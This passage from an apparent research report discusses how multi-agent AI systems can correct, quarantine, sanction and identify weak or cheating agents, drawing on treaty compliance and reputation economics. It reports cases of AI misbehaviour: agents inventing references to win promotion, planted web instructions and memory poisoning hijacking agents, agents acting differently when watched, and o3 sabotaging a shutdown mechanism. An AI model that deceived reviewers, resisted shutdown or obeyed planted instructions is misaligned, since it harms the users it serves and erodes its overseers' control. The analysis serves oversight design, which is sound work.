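| Both | 75.0 | 73.8 |

Correction worked well even though no agent knew why the coder's work was bad. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now very old, and they were easy to fool. In one case, an agent found a bug and then accepted the same faulty code once it included a comment saying the bug had been fixed.

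If correction takes too much effort, the team can move the weak agent to a role where its mistakes matter less. In *Is a team only as strong as its weakest link?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced one member at a time in a five-agent software team with a weaker model. A weak engineer made the project fail, while a weak product manager or project manager only reduced the share of features completed. A weak tester also reduced that share, but it saved money because it sent less work back to the engineer, so judging the tester by costs alone could have hidden its poor performance.

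When a team had several weak members, their effects on its completion rate multiplied. If each of three weak members alone would reduce the rate to 80% of normal, all three together would reduce it to about 51% (0.8³). Repairing one would raise it only to 64%, so a team may need to help several members before it sees much benefit.

Teams can also find useful work for weak members. In one test from *Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (2026), the weaker agents took over the reading. The team scored higher than the strong agent working alone and ran out of time in fewer sessions (5.4% compared with 12.8%).

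Pairing a weak agent with a strong one works less well if the two have to agree. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four models discuss a problem for four rounds and then vote. On five benchmarks, the teams scored 6% to 41% below their best member, even when they knew which member that was. They tended to settle on a compromise between the expert's answer and the others'. Letting the stronger agent decide would probably work better. However, compromising also limited the damage when one member tried to sabotage the team, so discussion may be safer when nobody knows whether a partner is weak or hostile.

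Replacing the weak agent can also lower the team's performance at first. In *TeamTR* (2026), replacing the smallest of three models with a newer, larger one immediately lowered the team's score on a mathematics test by 18%, and the score recovered only gradually. Preparing the new model on 500 examples before it joined largely prevented the drop.

Replacing an agent also helps little if the fault is in how the agents communicate. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) tested faults in the messages that agents sent each other. Changing the model rescued at most 4.5% of the failed runs, while letting the agents communicate as equals rescued 19% to 27%, because some of them could still get the information another way. This is compatible with the advantage that Huang and colleagues found for hierarchies, because they studied bad work rather than bad communication.

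### Removing an agent until it recovers

The MeshHeal system of Chen, Lin and colleagues combines correction with temporary removal. It deals with "gray failures", in which an agent still answers promptly but its work has become persistently worse, for example because a tool has broken or its memory is out of date. It works as follows:

1. **Review.** A neighbouring agent with the right skills scores each piece of work three times. If the middle score is low or the scores disagree, two reviewers discuss the work.
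2. **Correct.** If their score is also low, the reviewers produce a replacement before anyone uses the work.
3. **Compare.** The system compares the agent's last eight scores with those of healthy neighbours doing the same kind of task. An agent that falls somewhat behind has all its work reviewed by two agents.
4. **Isolate.** An agent that falls far behind twice in a row gets no more ordinary tasks.
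5. **Test.** After every ten tasks, the isolated agent becomes eligible for a trial task. If its scores recover, it returns to work, at first under close review.

In the main experiment, two of six agents switched to a much weaker model. MeshHeal still answered 83.9% of questions correctly. The best alternative, which had agents work in parallel and vote, reached 80.7% and used more than twice as much computation. A system that only steered work away from agents with bad reputations reached 65.3%.

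Correction protects the team while evidence of a fault accumulates. When the faults began at different times, MeshHeal took an average of 8 tasks to isolate one agent and 12 to isolate the other. Without the replacement step, accuracy on one benchmark fell by 5.6 points. About 45 tasks passed between an agent's recovery and its return to normal work. More frequent trials would shorten that delay but also give more work to agents that were still broken.

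Comparing agents with their neighbours also prevented wrongful removals. With one pair of models, a fixed pass mark isolated all four healthy agents, while the comparison isolated none. But the comparison would fail if most agents had the same fault, because none of them would stand out.

### Johnson's quarantine protocol

MeshHeal needs no sanctions, because none of its agents is trying to cheat. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes a protocol for shared knowledge bases whose contributors may include both agents like A and agents like B. Agents review each other's contributions, and votes from agents with better records count more.

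An agent that keeps violating norms first receives warnings, then limits on its activity, then suspended privileges, and finally a ban. The system enforces these restrictions itself because many agents do not remember earlier sanctions. The restrictions may still deter operators who pay attention.

An agent that seems broken goes into quarantine instead of moving up the ladder. Its votes count for less, and its contributions wait in a low-priority queue. The protocol treats random errors as a sign of malfunction and errors that depend on the quality of the contribution as a sign of bad intent. An operator can also start the quarantine by reporting a fault. The agent moves to the ordinary ladder if nobody repairs it before the quarantine expires.

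The deadline keeps reviewers from spending time on broken agents indefinitely, and it gives operators a reason to act. It suits malfunctions better than lasting weaknesses. Agent C sometimes misreads search results, and its operator may have no way to fix that. When the quarantine expired, C would start to receive sanctions for errors it could not avoid. Having another agent check C's work, or giving C a narrower set of tasks, would make more sense than quarantine or punishment.

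There is no evidence yet that the quarantine or the sanctions work. Johnson simulated 100 agents, ten of them broken, for 500 rounds, and repeated this 30 times in each of two scenarios. No agent ever accumulated enough violations to receive even the mildest sanction, so switching the sanctions off changed nothing. Johnson did not test the effect of quarantine separately. The simulation does support giving agents with better records more influence. Without this, the share of accepted contributions that were good fell from 83% to 79%, and from 81% to 74% when there were more hostile agents.

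### Starting with mild sanctions

Johnson's ladder follows the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had managed successfully for generations. In many of them, first-time offenders paid very little, and the penalty grew with repetition and with the seriousness of the offence. Ostrom called these graduated sanctions. A small fine was often enough of a reminder. Ostrom argued that a heavy fine for someone with an unusual problem could cause resentment and make that person less willing to comply later.

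Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, works through an example based on a prisoner's dilemma in which the payoffs are years in jail. Defecting always saves a player one year. Each defection brings an extra penalty of

λ × k

where k is the number of times the player has defected before and λ sets how fast the penalty grows. If λ is 0.4, the first four defections bring penalties of 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 years. The fourth therefore no longer pays, and a player who thinks ahead might stop sooner.

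The same rule would be ruinous for an agent that cannot comply. After ten violations it would have received 18 years in penalties and would still be unable to comply. Harré suggests letting old violations fade from the count, which would help an agent that slips occasionally but not one that fails all the time.

A better ladder would offer help on its lower steps, so that each step also tests a possible cause of the violation. Suppose that of 100 agents that break the citation norm, 30 don't know about it, 50 lack a search tool and 20 are defectors. The first response is a warning that explains the norm, and the 30 start to comply. The second is the offer of a search tool, which works for 45 of the 50. If all the defectors continue, 25 agents break the norm a third time, and 20 of them are defectors. The share of defectors among violators has risen from 20% to 80% before any agent has received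 a serious sanction.

By then, each defector has also committed two violations with almost no penalty, and it might get away with a third if it pretended that the new tool didn't work. That is tolerable for invented references, which can be deleted from the knowledge base, but it would not be for an agent that could empty a bank account on its first attempt.

### Management and enforcement in international treaties

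The best-developed debate about whether to help or punish violators concerns states that break treaties. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued for help in *On Compliance* (1993). They held that governments seldom break treaties as a calculated choice. More often, they argued, the treaty is ambiguous, the state lacks the capacity to carry it out, or the required changes take longer than expected. Their remedy, which they called management, includes clearer rules, open reporting, and technical and financial help. They also thought a treaty needs only an acceptable overall level of compliance, and that nobody can establish empirically how far states comply in general.

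Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They accepted that compliance was generally good and that enforcement had played little part in it. But they argued that many treaties require states to do little more than they would have done anyway. High compliance with such treaties doesn't show how states would behave under more demanding ones, where they would gain more by cheating.

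This fits the deterrence condition, since an agent gains more by breaking a norm that takes more effort to follow. If a knowledge base required only a title for each entry, agents would almost always comply without sanctions. Its managers would be wrong to conclude that agents would also look up their sources without sanctions.

Downs and colleagues warn against reading too much into good compliance figures, but they don't show that states usually cheat on purpose. There is also some direct evidence against the management view. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol, a treaty on air pollution, was clearly worded and gave its members enough time to adapt, and states with greater political capacity did not comply with it any better, so inability seems a poor explanation for the violations of that treaty.

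Whoever runs the knowledge base does not have to take the same view of every AI agent that violates a norm. They can give B a search tool and check whether it stops inventing references, a much quicker test than any treaty members could run on a government.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gave developing countries more time to comply. Since the early 1990s, a fund paid for by richer members has also covered the agreed extra costs of switching to other chemicals. A country that expects to miss a target despite its best efforts can report itself. A committee of members then investigates the causes, and the members can respond by providing assistance, issuing a formal caution or suspending treaty privileges, including those on trade and funding.

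In 1995, Russia warned that it could not stop making CFCs, the most important ozone-depleting chemicals, by the Montreal Protocol's deadline of January 1996. Its economy had shrunk dramatically since the Soviet Union collapsed. As an industrialised country, it was not eligible for the treaty's own fund.

The other members supported funding from a separate source, the Global Environment Facility, but made it conditional on Russia's reports and progress. They also restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals to other former Soviet states, over Russia's objections. Foreign donors later helped pay to close the factories, and Russia ended CFC production in 2000, nearly five years late.

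One case cannot show whether the money or the pressure mattered more. Russia was short of money, but its factories also earned something from every extra year of production, so both inability and self-interest probably delayed compliance. The members did not need to determine how much each contributed, because funding made compliance possible while the conditions and export limits made delay less attractive. The export limits also resembled a quarantine, since they kept Russian CFCs out of most other markets while Russia was returning to compliance.

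A knowledge base could make B a similar offer. It could lend B a search tool on condition that B's operator reports B's error rate every month, and it would hold B's entries as drafts until the rate falls. If the operator stopped reporting, the knowledge base would take back the tool and suspend B. These conditions would also limit what a defector could gain by pretending to need help.

### Who should pay for the help

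The treaty's fund pays only the extra costs of compliance, and we can use the same principle to decide who pays for B's search tool. Suppose the tool costs 20 points and B will write ten more entries. Better references are worth 1 point per entry to B's operator and 3 to readers. The total benefit is 40 points, so the tool is worth buying, but the operator gets only 10 of those points and will not buy it alone. If the knowledge base contributes slightly more than 10 points, the operator has a reason to pay the rest, and readers gain 30 points, far more than the knowledge base spends.

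If the tool were worth 3 points per entry to the operator, the operator would get 30 points of value for 20 and would need no contribution. Operators therefore have a reason to understate what a tool is worth to them. The knowledge base could check for this by looking at whether similar operators bought one without help.

The party that caused the inability should usually pay to remove it. If the knowledge base changes its citation format without notice and a hundred agents start to fail, it makes little sense to charge the agents' operators for the fix.

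### When to exclude an agent that is not at fault

Exclusion can be right even when everyone agrees that the agent is doing its best. Let v be the value of a completed task, e the chance of a serious error and H the harm the error does. Leaving aside the cost of repairs, the agent should keep the task only if

v > e × H

Suppose each of B's entries is worth 10 points, and 40% of them contain an invented reference that does 5 points of harm. The expected harm is 2 points per entry, so B's entries are worth having even before anyone repairs B. Now suppose another agent makes payments that are also worth 10 points each, but sends 2% of them to the wrong account, losing 1,000 points each time. The expected harm is 20 points per payment, so the system should take this agent off payments, even though it makes mistakes far less often than B.

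Supervision may make that unnecessary. If a person checks each payment, which subtracts 3 points, and catches nine errors in ten, the expected harm falls to 2 points and each payment is worth 5 points overall. Babu and Agrawal similarly recommend stronger checks, and possibly human confirmation, for purchases and other actions that nobody can undo, while an agent that only reads information can often try again.

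When supervision takes too many resources or catches too few errors, the agent should lose the task, but its good-faith score should stay the same. It could keep any work it does safely, and its operator should know what the agent would have to demonstrate to get the task back.

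## What happens when agents can be copied or replaced?

Taking an agent off a task achieves little if many copies of it carry on, or if its operator registers it again the next day under another name. Most ideas about sanctions and reputation were developed for people, who can't be copied and can't easily change their names.

### One violation, a thousand copies

An instance is one running copy of an agent. Suppose 1,000 instances of the same model version write for the knowledge base. Ten operators run them in 50 deployments of 20 instances each. The instances in a deployment share a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), a set of tools and a memory. When one instance invents a reference, the number of others likely to do the same depends on the cause:

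| Cause | Instances affected | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A disposition or weakness in the model's weights | All 1,000 | The developer retrains the model, or the operators switch to another |
| An operator's policy, such as telling every agent to win promotion at any cost | The operator's 100 | The operator changes its policy |
| A missing tool or a badly written prompt | The deployment's 20 | The operator adds the tool or rewrites the prompt |
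| An instruction planted on a web page | Those that read the page, or share a memory with one that did | The operator clears the memory and blocks the page |

Agent B lacks a search tool because of how it was deployed, so one purchase fixes the problem for 20 writers at once. Agent A may invent sources because training left the model disposed to cheat for promotion, in which case every instance has the same disposition. Or A's operator may have written a prompt that encourages cheating, in which case the other 49 deployments may be fine.

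Causes can also combine. A planted instruction may have reached only one instance, but the other 999 have the same weights and may be just as easy to hijack. Blocking the page that contained it would stop this attack, but preventing similar ones would require changing the model or its safeguards.

Reviewers may have to choose how many instances to suspend before they know the cause. Suppose a healthy instance is worth 10 points a day and a faulty one does 5 points of harm. If the fault is in one deployment's prompt, suspending all 1,000 instances loses the work of 980 healthy ones, or 9,800 points a day. If the fault is in the weights, suspending only 20 leaves 980 faulty instances at work, which do 4,900 points of harm a day. Let w be the probability that the weights are at fault. Suspending every instance is better only if

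4,900w > 9,800(1 − w), or w > 2/3

A quick check of other deployments can often show whether the weights are at fault. If the weights make every instance invent references in 10% of its entries, 50 entries from other deployments would all be clean only 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). The entries need to resemble the one that failed, because a disposition to cheat to get entries promoted won't show up in entries that nobody can promote. Unlike with a human employee, reviewers can also run the same model with another deployment's prompt, and a different model with the suspect prompt, to see which combination invents references.

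Copies also distort simple counts of violations. If thirty instances invent the same reference because of one flaw in their weights, counting thirty independent violations would make the flaw look like an organised campaign. Ethereum's designers deliberately accepted that risk in its correlation penalty because shared faults do more harm.

### Which target to sanction

A sanction has to reach something that can respond to it, or at least stop the violations. Each possible target has a different weakness:

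| Target | What a sanction can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | Stop one copy at once, for example after a hijacking | The operator can start an identical copy in seconds |
| Deployment | Stop every copy that shares a faulty prompt or tool | The operator can move the same setup to a new account |
| Model version | Keep out a fault in the weights wherever it appears | It also shuts out operators that have guarded against the fault |
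| Operator | Take money from someone who can repair or replace the agent | The operator may be anonymous, out of reach or unable to pay |

Suspending an instance can at most contain the harm it does. Many instances exist only for a single task, so a week's suspension does nothing beyond containment. Suspending a model version is justified when the fault is in the weights and operators have no good way to guard against it, but the knowledge base also needs a reliable way to identify the model each agent runs on.

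The operator is usually the best target for a fine, but it is hard to decide how much the fine should grow with the number of copies. If A's operator gains 10 points from each invented reference, 100 copies that each invent one will gain it 1,000 points, and a fine that stays the same as copies are added will soon stop deterring it. But if 100 copies invent references because of a flaw the operator couldn't have found, fining it 50 points per copy takes 5,000 points for one fault. A reasonable compromise would be to fine the operator in full for violations that ordinary testing would have caught and for any that continue after a warning, which would give operators a reason to test an agent before copying it.

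Who can impose the sanction depends on who controls the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three settings. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent and can stop any of them. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, and none can act alone on the whole system. In open environments, there is no central authority. The managers of a knowledge base can fine or expel an operator if its members have signed an agreement. On the open internet, they can refuse an agent's entries but may never find out who runs the agent.

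### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household that asks an AI assistant to speed up its internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and brings in cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the group has been routing the household's traffic through a defence contractor's network. The cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the instance that approved the route.

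Arbel and colleagues argue that the law needs two kinds of identity when agents can be copied or replaced. Thin identity ties an action to a human principal, much as banking rules tie a payment to a known customer. Thick identity picks out the AI agent itself, which may be one instance or many, by finding a group of AI entities that pursues stable, coherent goals.

Thin identity links agents to a responsible person, so a court or a knowledge base can fine that person, make them compensate victims or exclude all their agents without deciding how many agents took part. Arbel and colleagues consider this insufficient, partly because the person may be abroad, dead or penniless. They also argue that even a careful operator often cannot predict an agent's actions or monitor every step. They point out that it would be perverse to hold only Wal-Mart liable if one of its employees went on a murderous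 rampage.

The comparison with Wal-Mart probably understates how well thin identity can work for software. An operator can test 10,000 copies of an agent before deploying one and remove a bad habit from every copy overnight, which Wal-Mart cannot do with its staff. An operator that has to pay for its agents' violations therefore has far more ways to prevent them than an employer has, and if those methods fail, it can stop using the agent.

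Thick identity would let a sanction deter the agent directly. Arbel and colleagues illustrate what this requires with identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whichever twin misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If the twins are equally happy when either of them succeeds, Anna will gladly confess to whatever Betty has done, and only punishing both will work.

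Copies of an agent may or may not share a goal. Suppose the 20 instances in one deployment all aim to maximise the deployment's total number of promoted entries. Suspending one of them barely affects that total, so the sanction has to apply to the whole group, for example by barring the deployment from having entries promoted for a month.

If each instance instead cares only about its own entries, a group sanction still punishes cheating, but complying no longer offers much protection. If each of the other 19 instances has a 10% chance of cheating, at least one of them will cheat 86% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁹), and the group will be punished anyway. The threat then gives an instance only about a seventh as much reason to comply as an individual sanction of the same size.

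Nobody knows which description fits current models. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told the machine held their only copy, which suggests that some models treat other copies as a partial substitute for themselves. But these models are old, and the change in wording could have affected their behaviour for other reasons.

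Arbel and colleagues propose to avoid the question by creating a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp". Humans would own it and have to disclose their ownership, which provides thin identity. AI agents would run it, and every official act would need the company's digital certificate. The company would own the money and computing power that its agents need to pursue their goals, so a fine would make those goals harder to achieve. The agents in charge would therefore have a reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals. Companies whose agents chose badly would lose their resources and disappear. Arbel and colleagues argue that, over time, each surviving company would behave like a single agent with coherent goals.

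No A-corp exists yet, so this is a prediction. It depends on agents tracking the company's money and acting to protect it, which some language models may do only if instructed to. A company with few assets also has little to lose, and the owner of a failed company could register another unless the law prevents it.

### Starting again under a new name

In whitewashing, an agent drops an identity with a bad record and returns under a new one. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many independent participants, for example to review itself. Both are possible wherever new identities are easy to create.

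Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modeled how whitewashing affects cooperation. In every period, randomly paired strangers play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 1 point if both comply and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the other player loses 1. After each period, a fixed share of players leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but players can change their names without losing points.

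If names were permanent, players could keep everyone complying by punishing anyone who had broken the rules in the previous period. If players can change names freely, one can defect, collect 2 points, return as a newcomer and do it again. One solution is to make newcomers accept lower payoffs at first, as a form of dues. In a simple version, an established player defects against a newcomer, who complies anyway. A player who cheats and changes its name gains 1 point now but gets −1 instead of 1 the next time it meets an established player, so cheating is not worthwhile as long as the player is likely enough to still be in the game.

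Dues are wasteful because when an established player exploits a newcomer, the pair earns 1 point in total instead of 2. Friedman and Resnick considered a gentler rule under which players distrust newcomers only if an established player has just misbehaved. This rule works perfectly if nobody makes mistakes. But they proved that with a small, steady rate of accidents, or a few players who enjoy causing trouble, no stable arrangement achieves much more cooperation than dues do. Agents that break norms by accident are therefore one reason honest newcomers have to be treated with suspicion.

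In the knowledge base, dues could be a period without income. Suppose a new agent earns nothing for ten periods, and each period counts for 95% as much as the one before (a discount factor of 0.95). The agent loses

1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁹ = (1 − 0.95¹⁰) / (1 − 0.95) ≈ 8.0

periods' earnings. If reviewers catch every violation, cheating and starting again pays only when the one-off gain is larger than 8 periods' earnings plus any stake.

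If agent A earns 2 points per period and has a stake of 4 points, it would lose about 20 points by cheating, more than the 10 points it would gain from promotion. But if reviewers check only one entry in five, the expected loss falls to 4 points and the agent again gains by inventing references. These dues would make almost no difference to an agent that could steal 1,000 points in one payment.

An operator can also get around waiting periods by registering fifty identities on the same day and leaving most of them idle. After ten periods it has a stock of established identities, and each time it ruins the reputation of one, it can switch to another without waiting. Dues work better when they require something an operator can't provide for fifty agents at once, such as useful work or a deposit for each identity.

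Honest newcomers face the same probation as cheats, and those still learning to comply may face a much longer one. Suppose probation ends after ten consecutive periods without a violation. An agent that errs in 10% of periods needs about 19 periods on average, and one that errs in 40% needs about 411. It would be fairer to count all periods without a violation, consecutive or not, or to let newcomers earn full pay on easy tasks.

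Honest operators may also be tempted to switch names when new ones are easy to get. Suppose B has written 60 good entries and 40 with invented references, and its operator then buys it a search tool. Under the Beta score described earlier, B scores 0.60 and would need 307 clean entries to reach 0.9, compared with seven under a new name. To encourage operators to keep the names of repaired agents, the knowledge base needs a test that lets those agents clear their old records.

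Friedman and Resnick discuss two alternatives to dues. An entry fee lets established members trust newcomers immediately, but it keeps out people who would gain little from joining. With a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier, a certificate provider gives each person exactly one name for each setting without revealing who they are. Among AI agents, the limit would have to apply to operators, because an operator could get around a limit of one name per agent by copying the agent. An operator could still run hundreds of agents, but all their violations would count against the same certificate.

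### When a good reputation becomes a temptation

The calculation of dues assumes that an agent's earnings do not depend on its reputation. In practice, a trusted agent gets more work and handles more money. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models a market in which clients give more business to agents with higher scores and longer records. An honest agent earns a fee f on each unit of business. At any time, it can instead steal a share θ of the business it is handling and start again with almost no reputation. A better reputation therefore increases both what the agent can earn honestly and what it can steal.

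If reputations change very slowly, one unit of honest business per period is worth f/(1 − β), where β is the discount factor. Temptation grows with reputation when

θ > f / (1 − β)

In the model's standard example, θ is 0.7 and f is 0.06. With a discount factor of 0.95, honest work is worth 1.2 per unit of business and theft is worth 0.7, so an agent has more reason to behave well as its reputation grows. With a discount factor of 0.9, honest work is worth 0.6, less than theft, so a growing reputation makes theft more attractive.

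Starting again has a fixed cost of 0.05, so whether the second agent steals depends on how much business it handles. With these figures, theft is more profitable than honesty only when the agent handles more than about 45% of the most business it could ever attract. An agent could therefore behave perfectly for years and then steal when it became successful, without any change in its goals or abilities.

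A stake can prevent this. Suppose the agent has to deposit a share κ of the business it handles, and could otherwise have earned a return a on that money in each period. Theft is then worth θ − κ per unit, and honest work is worth (f − aκ)/(1 − β). With a discount factor of 0.9 and a return of 3%:

| Stake, as a share of business | Theft, per unit | Honest work, per unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
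| 0 | 0.70 | 0.60 | Theft pays for agents with a lot of business |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.57 | The difference is too small to cover the cost of starting again |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.54 | A better reputation now discourages theft |

The stake of 0.1 costs the honest agent 5% of its fee income. Gatta and colleagues also show that a larger stake never makes honest agents work harder and can make them work less, because it makes future business less profitable. A stake that stops A from cheating could therefore lead agent C's operator to spend less on double-checking. Gatta and colleagues recommend using the smallest stake that still deters cheating, and suggest paying interest on it.

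An agent that cheats may not need a new identity to escape most of the damage to its reputation. If one betrayal moves a score a tenth of the way towards zero, an agent with a score of 0.95 still has 0.855 afterwards, along with its long record. When Gatta and colleagues solved the model numerically, theft was generally worthwhile in fewer situations if the agent had to start again than if it could keep its old identity. This supports erasing an agent's reputation after a proven theft. But that would be a harsh response to an ordinary error, and the model doesn't include accidents. A system that used this remedy would need good evidence that the agent had acted deliberately.

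### What agents' public records contain

Since January 2026, agents have been able to register on Ethereum and collect public feedback under a proposed standard called ERC-8004. Anyone can create an identity, and no central authority checks who is behind it. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined every registration and review on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026:

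| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a live service address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as part of a Sybil group | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid feedback once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of manipulating a score | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

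Most of the registered identities are placeholders. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created almost half of the agents, and 1% of the wallets owned 58.5% of the agents. The standard prevents owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can easily open another wallet and rate the agent from there.

The share of fake reviewers is less certain than the table suggests. According to *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026), the method flags reviewers whose wallets received their first money from the same source. That doesn't prove one person controls them, because a platform might fund the wallets of many genuine users. The ease of manipulation is harder to dispute. One top rating was enough to lift the median rated agent above 90, a typical threshold for trusting it, and more than 98% of reviews included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task.

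These figures suggest that ERC-8004 scores alone can't meet the deterrence condition. An agent that loses its good reputation by cheating can buy another for a few cents, so almost any gain makes cheating worthwhile. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the scores in their present form can't serve as a sign of trustworthiness.

Requiring reviewers to pay for the service first would help less than one might expect, because a provider can use fake buyers to pay itself. *Anduin* (2026), a design for ranking services in agent markets, shows how. If the market ranks providers by their number of different buyers, a provider can invent 1,000 buyers that each pay it a tenth of a cent, for a total of one dollar. A ranking based on how much buyers similar to the customer have spent is even easier to manipulate. A single fake buyer can make a tiny purchase from a provider the customer already uses, so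 that it looks similar, and then make a large payment to the provider that controls it.

AgentValve limits how much a cheat can steal, however good its reviews are. Each agent decides how much money it will trust other agents with, and a payment goes through only if a chain of trust links connects the buyer to the seller. Suppose honest agents have only two links, worth 10 points each, to a cheat and its fake identities. The cheat can create another 10,000 identities that all vouch for one another, but honest agents still can't have more than 20 points at risk. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, losses stayed within the limit. Approving a common payment cost about 4 to 21 cents.

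A new seller in this system still has to buy its first link from one of a few trusted agents chosen at the start. Negative feedback permanently uses up trust, whether the seller cheated or made an honest mistake, so an error-prone seller like C would gradually lose access to buyers unless its good work earned it new links.

### Can reputation work for language-model agents at all?

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek argue in *Dissociative Identity* (2026) that the problem is more fundamental than how easily agents can change names. In their view, reputation cannot govern language-model agents because it depends on eight conditions that people meet by having a body. A person has one body, remembers being punished and can't be copied, whereas an agent consists of a model, a prompt, tools and a memory, all of which can be replaced. The title refers to dissociative identity disorder, a condition for which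 courts have struggled to decide who is responsible when one body seems to have several selves.

The table below lists the eight conditions and the case against agents, along with remedies that a knowledge base could try:

| Condition | Why agents may fail it | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | The operator can replace the parts behind a name | Tie the name to a record of its parts |
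| Continuity of behaviour | A new prompt can change how the agent acts | Test the agent again after a change |
| Repeated interaction | A different agent may turn up next time | Deal with operators that stay |
| Memory | The agent may start each task with a blank record | Keep the record centrally and show it to the agent |
| Observable behaviour | The agent may act differently when watched | Check ordinary work without warning |
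| Sensitivity to sanctions | The agent doesn't suffer from a bad reputation | Fine the operator |
| Costly identity | A new name is almost free | Require deposits or dues |
| Social learning | Instances don't see what happens to others | Publish sanctions where agents will read them |

Hu and colleagues also cite Cheng and Friedman's proof that no useful reputation system can resist Sybil attacks if it treats all participants symmetrically. This is a strong objection to systems that count every reviewer equally, but it doesn't rule out systems like AgentValve, which avoid symmetry by starting from a few trusted agents.

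One objection to the argument is that agents can be given a lasting memory. Hu and colleagues respond that an operator can erase or edit that memory, and an attacker can corrupt it. One attack they cite planted false memories with a 98.2% success rate. They add that a model that kept learning from experience would also keep changing, so its past would be a poorer guide to its future.

The knowledge base could get around the first problem by keeping the record itself and showing it to the agent before each task. Some models do respond to what they read about penalties and reputations, as in the purchasing experiment and the donation game with gossip. They didn't need bodies to do this, so the requirement that an agent must feel its losses seems too strong, at least for models like these. But a record doesn't guarantee a response. Anchor kept offending in CoordX World no matter how many sanctions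 it received.

Holding operators accountable is a better reply, because an operator has a lasting identity, remembers fines and wants to avoid them. Hu and colleagues accept that this works today for services with an identifiable operator. They expect it to fail as agents increasingly hire other agents, because the person at the end of a long chain may take the blame without having had much control. It would fail completely for agents that earn their own money and have no operator.

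That is a good reason to worry about open markets, but a knowledge base can choose whom it admits. It could require every agent to have a named operator with a deposit, and hold that operator responsible for any agents its agents hire. Hu and colleagues would say that the operator, rather than the agent, then has the reputation. That distinction hardly matters to readers who want fewer invented references.

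The last reply is to stop using reputation as a punishment and use it only for prediction, which doesn't require agents to fear sanctions or learn from what happens to others. A weather forecaster's record is useful whether or not the forecaster cares about it. Similarly, B's record shows that its references need checking, even though no penalty will improve them.

Copying can make an agent's behavior easier to predict. If an agent breaks a norm in 10% of its entries, ten entries from one instance give an estimate with a standard error of 9.5 percentage points. Ten entries from each of the 20 instances in its deployment reduce the standard error to about 2 points, if the instances make their errors independently. Unlike a human newcomer, a new instance of a well-tested deployment can therefore start with a useful record.

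Hu and colleagues object that such records mislead because operators change the parts behind a name, sometimes without telling anyone. They also warn that an agent can complete thousands of small jobs honestly in a few hours and then cheat on a large one. The model by Gatta and colleagues includes the same risk, since an agent in it can be honest while it has little business and steal once it has a lot. A knowledge base that uses records for prediction should therefore count success on small jobs as evidence about other small jobs, and raise the value of the work it gives an agent only in steps small enough that it could withstand the loss.

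## What happens when an agent's abilities change quickly?

Operators often replace an agent's components but keep its name when something better comes out, which now happens every few months. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people can solve all of the games, while leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the standard setup by early September. An agent that claimed in March that it couldn't learn an unfamiliar tool without a manual was probably telling the truth, but by September the same claim needed to be checked.

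Other models have improved much less. In ARC Prize's list of results, two models from October 2026, Meta's Muse Spark Open and Inception's Mercury 3 Preview, still score under 1%. A system therefore can't set a single date when an excuse stops being valid for all agents. It has to find out what each agent can do now.

### How an old record misleads

If agent B's operator gives it a better model and a search tool, B's old violations still lower its score, so reviewers may keep it away from work it can now do well.

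The opposite mistake is more dangerous. An agent with 1,000 clean entries may switch to a new model and keep its good reputation, although those entries only record what the old model did. Reviewers will then check the new model least in its first weeks, which is when they have the least information about it.

Greater ability can also turn an agent into a defector without changing its goals. Suppose an agent gains 10 points from inventing a reference and loses 50 if reviewers catch it. If reviewers catch half of its clumsy inventions, the expected penalty is 25 points and the agent has no reason to cheat. If an upgrade to a new model makes its inventions more convincing and reviewers catch only one in ten, the expected penalty falls to 5 points and the agent benefits from cheating. A more capable agent may also receive more valuable work, which raises the gain from cheating.

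When an agent lacks a tool it needs to follow a norm, reviewers may not notice that it is also unwilling to follow the norm. An upgrade that supplies the tool can expose this unwillingness, and reviewers might then blame the upgrade for it, even though the agent was already unwilling.

### Do newer models behave better?

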